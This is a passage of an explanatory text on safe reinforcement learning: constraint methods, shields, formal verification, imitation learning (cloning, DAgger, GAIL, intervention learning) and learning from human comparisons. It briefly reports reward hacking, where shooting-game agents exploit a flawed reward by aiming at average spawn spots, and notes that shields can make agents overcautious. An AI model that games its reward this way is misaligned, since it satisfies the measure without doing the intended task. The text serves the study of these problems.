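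Unlike a simple test for lava, a rule about a sequence of actions can depend on information the robot doesn't receive. Whether a left turn breaks the first rule depends on the robot's earlier actions, which aren't among its nine inputs. In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, a later version of the work, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can violate the Markov assumption, and they leave the problem to future research.

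### The same rules with a fixed penalty

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022), used scenarios without a constrained algorithm. The researchers trained an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. To leave bandwidth for other users, they wrote a scenario that blocks a third consecutive increase in speed. Whenever the agent chose the blocked action, it received a fixed penalty instead of its usual reward for that step.

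The team had to find the right penalty size by experiment. The agent didn't learn the rule with a penalty below 2, and it had trouble learning its main task with a penalty of 10 or more. With a penalty of 4.5, violations fell from 9–11% of steps to about 0.34%, and the agent eventually earned about as much reward as one trained without the rule. But it needed about 40,000 rounds of training to reach that reward, compared with about 3,000 without the rule.

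With one rule, the range of workable penalties was wide enough to find by hand, but finding a good penalty for the Turtlebot was harder. In the later version of their work, Corsi and colleagues tried fixed penalties of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5 on it. The smallest kept the success rate high but didn't reduce violations, while the larger two reduced both violations and success. The constrained method did about as well as the best penalty on each measure. However, they tested only three values, and a good penalty may lie between 0.1 and 1.0.

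### Checking a trained network with mathematics

A violation rate near zero describes only the episodes that someone has run. Formal verification tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. The engineer specifies the range and a forbidden output, and a program called a verifier searches for an input in that range that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the engineer has a concrete example of the fault, and if it proves that none exists, the network obeys the rule throughout the range. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output should stay below 40 for all non-negative inputs. The verifier finds that the inputs 2 and 3 produce an output of 48.

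Corsi and colleagues ran a verifier called Marabou on 60 Turtlebot networks trained without the rules and 60 trained with all three. Every network had passed a cutoff of 85% success, and each query could take up to 36 hours. The verifier proved nothing in favour of the networks trained without rules. It found violations in 171 of their 180 queries and gave no answer in the other 9. The networks trained with rules did much better:

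| Rule | Proved to obey | Violation found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| No turns larger than 180° | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | 34 | 9 | 17 |

More than a third of these networks could still turn back and forth for some input, although they almost never did so in simulation. These figures don't support the claim in Corsi and colleagues' introduction that verification proved their agents safe to deploy in any environment, and they write in their limitations section that the method doesn't fully guarantee safety. None of the three rules concerns collisions, so a network could pass every query and still drive into a wall. Some violations, however, may involve combinations of sensor readings that no real room would produce.

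Verification is therefore most useful for choosing among trained networks. An engineer can train many and keep only those that pass. The main obstacle is computation. The Turtlebot networks have only two hidden layers of 32 units each, yet a fifth of the queries on the networks trained with rules ended without an answer.

### Shields

Verification finds faults after training, while a shield stops the agent from acting on them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from earlier work on software controllers. The designer writes a rule, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model with a finite number of states. The model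 doesn't need probabilities, but it has to include everything the environment might do.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can make sure it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is one of these.

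This makes the shield act well before a violation. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a 100-litre tank fills at up to 2 litres per second while its valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the action the agent chose if it is unsafe.

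### One shield decision worked by hand

Suppose the game character is running towards lava, and the rule is that it must never touch it. The character is at tile 0, and the lava starts at tile 4. In the designer's model, "run" moves the character two tiles and leaves it running, while "brake" makes it slide one or two tiles and then stop. A running character can't turn. The agent chooses "run", and a post-posed shield checks the choice.

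| Action now | Position after this step | Position if it brakes next | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Tile 2, still running | Tile 3 or 4 | Block |
| Brake | Tile 1 or 2, standing still | No change | Allow |

Running would take the character to tile 2, which is dry, but from there running again would take it into the lava, and braking might too. The shield therefore replaces "run" with "brake". The character might have slid only one tile and stopped in time, but the shield has to guard against the worst outcome in the model. If the lava started at tile 5, the shield would let the character run.

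With a 1% limit on lava, the character could have taken the risk. The shield enforces a complete ban from the first step of training, so the agent doesn't have to learn the rule by breaking it.

When the shield replaces "run" with "brake", training can either punish the agent for choosing "run" or credit "run" with the reward that "brake" earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may contain unsafe choices in both cases, so the shield has to stay in place after training. A post-posed shield also has the advantage that engineers can add it to an agent that is already trained.

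### What a shield's guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the model covers everything the environment does. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that the agent could not prevent.

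Both results depend on the model's accuracy. If the character sometimes slides three tiles but the model allows for only two, the shield will sometimes let it run into lava. If the model allows for slides of ten tiles that never happen, the shield will keep the character away from a lot of safe ground. Corsi and colleagues criticise shields for relying heavily on prior knowledge and for preventing agents from finding original solutions. They cite research on automated driving in which such restrictions made agents overcautious and could lead to a stalemate. They were promoting a rival method, but a coarse model would have this effect.

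Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax the need for an exact model by letting the designer give a set of possible probabilities for each change of state. The agent then has to satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability, even if the true values are the worst in the set. They prove that their shield allows every policy that meets this standard and no others. Engineers can also estimate the sets by sampling the environment, but the estimates, and therefore the guarantee, are then only probably correct.

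### Supervisors built from automata

Some rules concern only the order of the agent's actions and can be enforced without a model of the environment. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that is likely to malfunction if it turns right twice in a row. The designer expresses the rule as an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a sequence of actions. The automaton acts as a supervisor and disables any action that would complete a forbidden sequence.

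Disabling actions can interfere with learning. The classic algorithms, which estimate the value of each action in each state, are certain to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Chen proves that a supervisor preserves this property if and only if the rule "covers" the environment. This means that for every action in every state except the goal, some permitted sequence leads to that state and allows that action next.

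Chen illustrates the condition on a four-by-four grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. Suppose the agent may not move right twice in a row. If it moves right from the start, it can't move right again immediately. But if it reaches the same square by going down, right and up, it can. Every action is available in every square by some route, so the condition holds. Now suppose the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. It can never enter the top row by moving down, so it can never move right there, and the condition fails.

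The condition protects the policy that is best for the original task without the rule, and that policy may break the rule. For example, some of the shortest paths across the grid include two consecutive moves to the right. A designer who wants the rule to hold after training would therefore have to keep the supervisor running.

A ban on lava can never meet the condition, because stepping into lava is unacceptable on any route. This isn't necessarily a fault in the ban, since the best policy without it may be to run through the lava.

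Checking the condition in Chen's result in advance requires a complete model of the environment in which each action has only one possible outcome, although running the supervisor does not require one. A badly chosen rule can also disable every action at once, which leaves the agent stuck and ends the episode early.

### Cutting off future reward

Simulations of walking robots often end an episode when the robot falls. The robot loses the reward it could have earned later, so it learns to stay upright. *CaT* ("constraints as terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extends this to rules such as a limit on the torque, or turning force, at each joint.

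Cutting off all future reward after any violation, the obvious way to enforce constraints, failed completely when researchers tried it on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. They suggest that an untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from.

CaT instead removes a fraction δ of the future reward, and the fraction depends on how serious the violation is. For each constraint i,

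δᵢ = pᵢ × min(1, vᵢ / mᵢ)

Here vᵢ is how far the robot exceeds the limit, mᵢ is a running average of the largest violations in recent batches, and pᵢ is a maximum that the designer sets. The largest δᵢ at a step becomes δ. Training multiplies the rewards at that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, but the simulation continues.

Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, the robot applies 3.6, and mᵢ is 1.2. The violation is 0.6, or half of mᵢ. With pᵢ at 0.25, δ is 0.125, so the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from then on. If it does the same at the next step, it keeps 87.5% of that, or about 77%. The robot keeps more of its reward when the violation is smaller, so it benefits from moving back towards the limit even before it can meet it.

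Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for hard foot impacts. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore before the constraints became stricter. The method also requires non-negative rewards, because an agent that expects negative rewards would benefit from losing them. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method to train legged robots that rely on vision, adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step to keep rewards positive.

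In simulation on flat ground, the CaT robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing constrained algorithm exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward, although the team used their own reproduction of that algorithm and only four seeds. They then transferred policies trained in simulation to a real Solo-12 robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, cross a slope and climb onto a platform about as high as its body. Each version made 160 attempts in total.

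| Version | Successful attempts | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following speed commands | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed commands written as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Reward, with style rules on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Most of the difference between the first two versions came from the sideways stairs, which the robot climbed in 42.5% of attempts with the reward and in 85% with the constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the constraint made the robot explore riskier movements, which would also explain the extra torque. External cameras supplied the map of the terrain, so these runs didn't test whether the robot could detect the obstacles with its own sensors.

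The third version failed so often because its style rules still applied on rough terrain. These rules make the robot's movements look natural, for instance by keeping its body level. They suit flat ground, but a robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform. The other two versions switched the rules off on rough terrain, so the designers had to specify both the rules and when they applied.

CaT does not offer a shield's guarantee, because it does not block movements. Even when pᵢ is 1, a violation only removes the robot's future reward. The method is simple to add to existing training code and needs no multipliers, but the designer can't directly control the event rate. For the lava rule, a violation is either 0 or 1, so each step in lava would remove up to a fraction pᵢ of all later reward. The formula has no term for a limit of 1%, so a designer who wanted that rate would have to find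 the right pᵢ by trial and error.

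## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

All the methods so far need somebody to write a test, a rule or a limit, but some behaviour is hard to describe that way. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that an expert can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily or safely than anyone can program it or write a reward function for it. They also warn that reinforcement learning may work better where an agent can practise easily, as in a good simulator. A video game also allows easy practice, so the game character is a demanding test case for learning from demonstrations.

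Suppose a skilled player records fifty runs. Each recording lists the states the player encountered and the action they took in each. On Roy and colleagues' Arena map, a state would be the 53 numbers that the agent observes, and an action would be the player's movement command. The player has to meet the designer's targets while playing, because nothing else in the recordings specifies those targets. If the player faces the marker only 80% of the time, an agent that copies the player perfectly will do the same.

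### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning applies supervised learning to these pairs. The network receives a state and outputs a probability for each action, and training reduces the loss

loss(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the sum runs over all recorded pairs, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the network gives the action the player took. If the player turned left and the network gave "left" a probability of 90%, that step adds −ln 0.9, or 0.11, to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6. For a continuous action, such as a joystick's angle, the network can output a bell curve over angles, or training can reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles.

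Cloning needs no reward function and no practice in the environment, which makes it simple and fairly stable. Engineers also use it as a starting point for reinforcement learning, for example by first training driving models on human trajectories. A cloned agent can't hack a reward because it has none. But the loss doesn't reflect which actions matter, so a wrong turn on open ground counts as much as one beside the lava.

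### How small errors compound

A network that copies the player on 99% of recorded steps can still fail when it plays, because its own actions determine which states it meets next. One wrong turn may take the character to the edge of a lava field that the player always kept well away from. The recordings contain no example of how to leave, so another mistake is likely, and it may take the character further from anything the player did. The agent causes this distribution shift itself, whereas distribution shift usually comes from a change in the environment.

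A short derivation shows how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run and ε the average chance of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so ε describes its error rate. The chance of at least one mistake in the run is therefore at most Tε. If a bad step costs at most 1, a run with a mistake can cost at most T more than the expert's run. The expected extra cost is then at most

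Tε × T = T²ε

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 bad steps, which is all of them. If the character never recovers from its first mistake, the chance that step t is bad is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives a more exact figure of about 37 bad steps, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

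| Steps | Error rate | Bad steps if mistakes don't spread | Bad steps with no recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the number of bad steps. Recovering by accident reduces that number only a little. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the number of mistakes made in predicting a sequence where each output depends on the one before. A wrong output leads to more wrong outputs until a second mistake cancels the first. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the formula gives about 28.7 mistakes.

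Ross and colleagues observed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple linear model learned to steer from the screen image. The cloned driver kept falling off. Recording more laps didn't help, because the expert's laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so it never demonstrated what to do when right up against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there.

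### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes:

1. The expert plays, and a network learns to copy the recordings.
2. The network plays. For each state it gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. These new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new network trains on the whole collection.
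4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designer keeps the network that does best in validation.

In the game example, the player would watch the agent run along the edge of the lava and indicate at each step which way they would have gone. The training data then includes the bad positions the agent gets into, each paired with the right response.

The improved bound is uTε, where u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the character looks away from the marker and an expert would need three steps to turn back. If u is 3, T is 100 and ε is 1%, the bound is 3 bad steps, compared with 100 for cloning. If a wrong step can send the character over a cliff and ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

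The two bounds also use different error rates. For cloning, ε is measured on the expert's states, but for DAgger it is measured on states the learners visited. The learners' states are more varied, so a network may find it harder to keep its error rate to 1% on them. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u and T, with an expert available in every round.

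In the kart game, DAgger used about 1,000 labelled images per round. The learned driver almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chose at random among several learned policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, on stages around 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Giving the expert control part of the time in early rounds raised the average to 3,030, possibly because Mario then spent less time stuck and the data were more varied.

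The team also tested handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. The gain was small because a wrong guess changes only a small part of what the program sees next, and errors compound badly only when actions strongly influence later states.

### When cloning avoids quadratic growth

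The T² bound was long a standard argument for involving an expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this argument is weaker than it looked. Earlier analyses started from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead use p, the chance that the learner and expert choose differently at least once during a run. The learner's expected reward is then at most pR below the expert's, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn.

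For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, p is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, since the two behave identically until they first disagree. The analysis therefore never has to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the learner's states, which is where the extra factor of T came from. The logarithmic loss suits this measure, because the log probabilities of the actions in a run add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of choices. With n demonstrations, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

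8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the run matters only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

For a set of a million policies and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is about 17.5, so the bound is 140R/n. With 1,400 demonstrations, the bound is R/10, which is 10 points of reward in a 100-step run and 20 in a 200-step run. With 50 demonstrations, the bound is larger than R and guarantees nothing, although cloning may still work.

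One of the three conditions for this result is that the same network is used at every step of the run. If each step has its own policy, the number of possible policies grows so fast with T that quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can then do better than cloning.

The expert also has to be deterministic. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T² when every step earns reward, and Foster and colleagues prove that labels on the learner's own states can't prevent this growth in general. The error may also shrink much more slowly, so that halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of demonstrations can still grow only in proportion to T if no single action changes the expected result by much.

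Finally, the network must be able to represent the expert's policy. If it gets some fraction of steps wrong no matter how much data it has, that part of the error can still be multiplied by the length of the run, as in the older bound.

A human player is unlikely to meet the last two conditions. A player may pass a lava field on the left in one run and on the right in the next, and may react to on-screen details that aren't among the agent's 53 numbers. The kart experiment may not have met these conditions either. A linear model given an image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels probably couldn't represent a person's steering, which would help explain why extra laps made no difference.

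Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to satisfy the conditions. The experts were trained neural networks, and the learners had the same architecture with newly initialised weights. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, with total reward held to a fixed scale, longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap between learner and expert. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. Longer sequences needed a more complicated expert, so the learner had more to represent.

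Live experts can still be useful despite these results. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but an easy second move can correct any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived but expect interaction to help in practice for similar reasons, which have little to do with the length of the run.

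### Inferring the reward behind the recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the expert's purpose, in the form of a reward function R for which the expert's policy π_E satisfies

J_R(π_E) ≥ J_R(π) for every policy π

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) classifies inferring a reward function from demonstrations as indirect imitation, because a reinforcement learning algorithm still has to turn the reward function into a policy. This approach is attractive because the demonstrator's goal may still apply on a new map where copied movements would fail. Some related methods infer limits rather than rewards from demonstrations.

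The difficulty is that many reward functions satisfy the inequality. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, since every policy is then equally good. Neither doubling all the rewards nor applying the potential-based shaping described earlier changes which policy is best. The recordings also contain little information about places the player never visited.

Suppose the player can take a dry path of 12 steps or a shortcut of 8 steps, 3 of them in lava, and always takes the dry path. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and each step in lava a further penalty of c, the total penalty is 12 for the dry path and 8 + 3c for the shortcut. The dry path is better whenever c is greater than 4/3, so lava penalties of 2, 20 and 2,000 fit the recordings equally well.

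On a new map, the detour around the same 3 tiles of lava might take 20 extra steps. An agent with a penalty of 2 would run through the lava, because the penalties total only 6, while an agent with a penalty of 20 would go round. The recordings can't show which is right. They also can't show the designer's 1% limit, since a player who never touches lava would behave the same way under a limit of zero.

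Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among reward functions. One rule is to choose the reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by the widest margin. Another is to assume that the expert's behaviour is as random as possible while still matching certain averages in the recordings. The choice of rule affects how the agent behaves in places the demonstrations don't cover, so its behaviour there depends on the designer's assumptions.

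A typical algorithm estimates a reward function, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's behaviour with the recordings, and adjusts the estimate. The expert is needed only for the recordings, but the agent needs a lot of practice in the environment, or an accurate model of it. That practice provides information that cloning lacks, and Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduces the effect of the run's length.

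### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids training a policy from scratch for each new guess. It trains two networks in turn. One, the discriminator, receives pairs of states and actions, some from the expert and some from the agent, and outputs D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the expert. The other network is the agent's policy, which improves by reinforcement learning on a reward that rises with D, such as

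−log(1 − D(s, a))

A pair that the discriminator rates at 90% earns a reward of 2.3, one rated at 50% earns 0.69, and one rated at 10% earns 0.11. If the character strays to the edge of the lava, its actions there look unlike anything in the recordings and earn little reward, so it learns to stay away or to return. Cloning gives no such signal, because a cloned agent never sees the results of its own actions in training.

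Ideally, training ends when the discriminator performs no better than chance. Its output is then about the same for every pair it receives, so the designer gets a policy but not a reward function that would be useful elsewhere.

The extra practice takes many steps. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared cloning and GAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. Both learned from 20,000 steps of human driving. The cloned driver completed none of its test drives, and GAIL's driver completed 14% after another million steps of practice. Both methods were baselines for the researchers' own technique, so they had less reason to tune them well.

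Gomaa and Mahdy (2023), in *Unveiling the Role of Expert Guidance*, had more trouble with GAIL in a game about shooting birds. GAIL alone hadn't converged after well over a million steps. Combined with cloning, it reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1 after about 500,000 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.98 after 162,000. The reward function was easy to write, with a point for a hit and a small penalty for a miss, so demonstrations could add little.

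A harder version of the game had limited ammunition and birds of different values. The reinforcement learning agent learned where birds appear on average, aimed at those spots and barely moved the cursor. Gomaa and Mahdy then trained GAIL with the game's own reward added, and it learned the same strategy. It scored 1.67, while the human demonstrator, who aimed at individual birds, averaged 1.5. Gomaa and Mahdy conclude that reliance on demonstrations limits the use of loopholes, but in this version that was true only of cloning, which never learned to play. The demonstrations didn't prevent reward hacking when GAIL was also trained on the flawed reward.

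### What one takeover can teach

DAgger requires the expert to choose an action for every state the agent visits, which is tedious for a person. In learning from interventions, the person watches the agent and takes over only when it is about to go wrong. Some of these methods clone only the person's actions during takeovers.

Cai and colleagues point out that a careful supervisor takes over early, before the car is in danger, so the recorded corrections come from fairly safe states. The agent still has no data on the dangerous states it was heading for and may keep heading for them.

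Their method, Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), uses a forecast to fill the gap. Once a second, which is every ten steps, the program takes the agent's proposed action and calculates where the car would go if it repeated that action for the next ten steps. The screen shows this path as a line of dots, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road. At each step of a takeover, the program does the following:

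- It stores the current state and the person's action as an ordinary example for cloning.
- It works out what the agent would have done in that state and predicts the next few states that this action would lead to.
- For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a comparison in which the person's action is better than the agent's.

Cai and colleagues used four predicted states for driving, so each step of a takeover yields one example for cloning and five comparisons, one at the actual state and one at each predicted state. In the game, suppose the player steers the character left when it is four tiles from the lava. The program would record that "left" is better than "straight on" at that tile and at the predicted positions ahead, including the one at the lava's edge, which the character never reached.

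The loss has one part for each kind of data:

loss = −E[ log π(a_h | s) ] − E[ log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) ) ]

Here a_h is the human's action, a_n is the agent's, s is a state in which the human was driving, and s̃ is a state in the set of comparisons. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparisons count. The first part is the cloning loss, and the second part falls as the human's action becomes more probable relative to the agent's.

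The method assumes that the person's action would still be right several steps further along the predicted path, which becomes less plausible the further ahead it predicts. A gentle turn may be enough four tiles from the lava but not at its edge. But if the method predicts too few states, the comparisons miss the dangerous part of the path. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's performance that includes both kinds of error, and in the driving task the best results came from predicting four steps ahead.

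Five university students with driving licences and gaming experience took part in the human tests. The table compares PPL with five other methods. In Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, the agent decides when to request help, and in Proxy Value Propagation, it learns to avoid actions that lead people to take over.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total practice steps | Successful test drives |
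|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | None | 0% |
| GAIL | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 14% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 10,000 | 36% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 10,000 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |

The human driver succeeded in 95% of drives, so PPL closed much, but not all, of the gap. Training took about 12 minutes, although a person had to watch throughout.

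In further tests, Cai and colleagues replaced the human expert with a trained neural network and removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% using only the cloning loss and 4% using only the comparisons. Cloning the expert's action in the predicted states, without marking the agent's action as worse, gave 36%, so the predicted states were useful mainly for teaching the agent what to avoid. Forecasting with a simple formula for a car's motion instead of the simulator gave 78%, so the method doesn't depend on a perfect forecast. All the tests took place in simulation.

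A one-second forecast suits the lava requirement better than the marker requirement. The player can see that the character is about to step into lava, but can't tell from ten steps whether it will have faced the marker for 90% of the run. To teach the 90% rate, the player would have to keep a running count and take over when the rate fell too low.

### Imperfect demonstrators

Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, and they list this as a limitation. Celemin and colleagues note that human teachers make mistakes and can be inconsistent. Teachers also have to adapt to an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns.

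Gomaa and Mahdy tested the effect of poor demonstrations in a simple version of their shooting game. One person recorded two sets of demonstrations, playing as well as possible in the first and missing some birds on purpose in the second. The average rewards were 0.997 and 0.81. Agents trained with a combination of behavioural cloning and GAIL learned from both sets, but training took twice as long with the poor one. The evidence is weak because it comes from one demonstrator and one game, and deliberate misses may not resemble a beginner's errors.

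Occasional mistakes in demonstrations are easier to overcome than habits. If the player takes the right action at a certain tile in 90% of recordings and the wrong one in the other 10%, a cloned network will learn roughly those probabilities, and an agent that always takes the most probable action will get that tile right every time. But if the player always cuts a corner through the lava, cloning will reproduce the habit, and inverse reinforcement learning will infer that lava is harmless or that the shortcut is worth the harm.

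Skill at the task doesn't guarantee useful recordings either. In Cai and colleagues' driving task, the human expert succeeded more often than the neural network expert, 95% to 83%. Yet cloning 20,000 steps of the human's driving gave no successful drives, while cloning as many of the network's gave 12%. GAIL succeeded 14% of the time when trained on the human's driving and 34% when trained on the network's. Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Foster and colleagues' conditions suggest a reason. A neural network's driving depends only on the numbers it receives, so another network can learn to reproduce it, whereas a person may respond to other things, and may respond differently each time.

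Gammelli and colleagues raise a related problem for robots. A person's body differs from a robot's, so the robot may be unable to perform some demonstrated movements. Demonstrations also contain much that is irrelevant to the task, so the learner has to work out which parts to copy.

### More demonstrations or different ones

If a network can represent the expert, more demonstrations should bring it closer, and Foster and colleagues' bound falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But the kart laps show that adding more demonstrations of the same kind can fail to help at all. Cai and colleagues' recent results suggest that the choice of states can matter more than the amount of data.

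The cleanest comparison uses the neural network expert and only the cloning loss. Cloning 20,000 steps of complete demonstrations led to 12% success, while cloning about 2,000 steps from takeovers led to 42%. The expert, task and loss were the same, so the takeovers probably helped because they provided examples from situations that the learner had got itself into.

The size of the advantage varies by task. In a simulated task where a robot arm wipes a whiteboard, cloning 10,000 expert steps gave 11% success, while PPL reached 80% with about 200 steps. In a harder one, fitting a metal ring over a peg, cloning 100,000 steps gave 2%, while PPL needed 48,000 steps to reach 51%. The expert succeeded only 60% of the time at that task, because a small error in the gripper's position spoiled the grasp.

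An agent that learns slowly, however, keeps making mistakes, so the person has to keep taking over. A large number of corrections is therefore not a sign of good teaching. In the human driving tests, Expert Intervention Learning used 6,900 human steps, more than any other interactive method, but succeeded in only 1% of drives.

A player who wants to avoid live supervision can record recoveries in advance, for example by starting some demonstrations at the edge of the lava or with the marker out of sight. But the player then has to guess which mistakes the agent will make, whereas DAgger and takeovers collect examples of its actual mistakes.

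## Learning from human comparisons

People can judge behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people choose between clips of the agent, and the agent is trained with a reward model fitted to their choices.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from human comparisons to deep neural networks. Researchers had already tried it on smaller problems, often asking people to compare whole runs. The main obstacle was the amount of judging, because a deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of practice and no person can score all of it. Once a reward model has learned to predict what the person would choose, it can do the scoring instead.

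### The training loop

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program cuts two clips from its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good, or say that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model, a neural network that gives a number to each step, trains on all the choices collected so far.
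4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.
5. The improved agent behaves differently, so the program draws new clips from its behaviour and the loop continues.

The stages overlap in practice, with the agent practising while the person watches clips. Christiano and colleagues ask for comparisons most often at the start of training, and about half as often each time the number of training steps doubles. In some later variants, people compare clips only for safety, and the agent learns a cost from their answers. In others, another AI model makes the comparisons.

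The reward model's numbers become predictions through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))

Here r̂(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to the steps of clip A. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training reduces the loss −ln P, where P is the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip.

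### One comparison worked by hand

Take two clips of the game character, each 25 steps long. In clip A, the character runs straight towards the goal and crosses lava on 3 steps. In clip B, it walks around the lava and gets closer to the goal on only 10 steps. Suppose the reward model currently gives 0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.3 for each step in lava.

| | Steps towards the goal | Steps in lava | Total | Predicted chance of being chosen |
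|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 25 | 3 | 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 | 64.6% |
| Clip B | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 35.4% |

The person picks clip B, so the loss is −ln 0.354, or 1.04. It would have been 0.44 if they had picked A. If training adjusts only the lava penalty and keeps the reward for progress fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to the penalty is −3 × 0.646, because clip A contains three lava steps and the model gave a 64.6% chance that the person would pick it. A step size of 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.3 to 0.494. Clip A's total falls to 1.02, and the model now rates the clips almost equally.

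A real reward model would also have changed its other numbers. Clip A contains more progress as well as more lava, and the person didn't say why they preferred clip B, so their choice is also evidence that they dislike progress. Other comparisons are needed to determine whether they do, such as one between a fast clip and a slow clip that both contain no lava.

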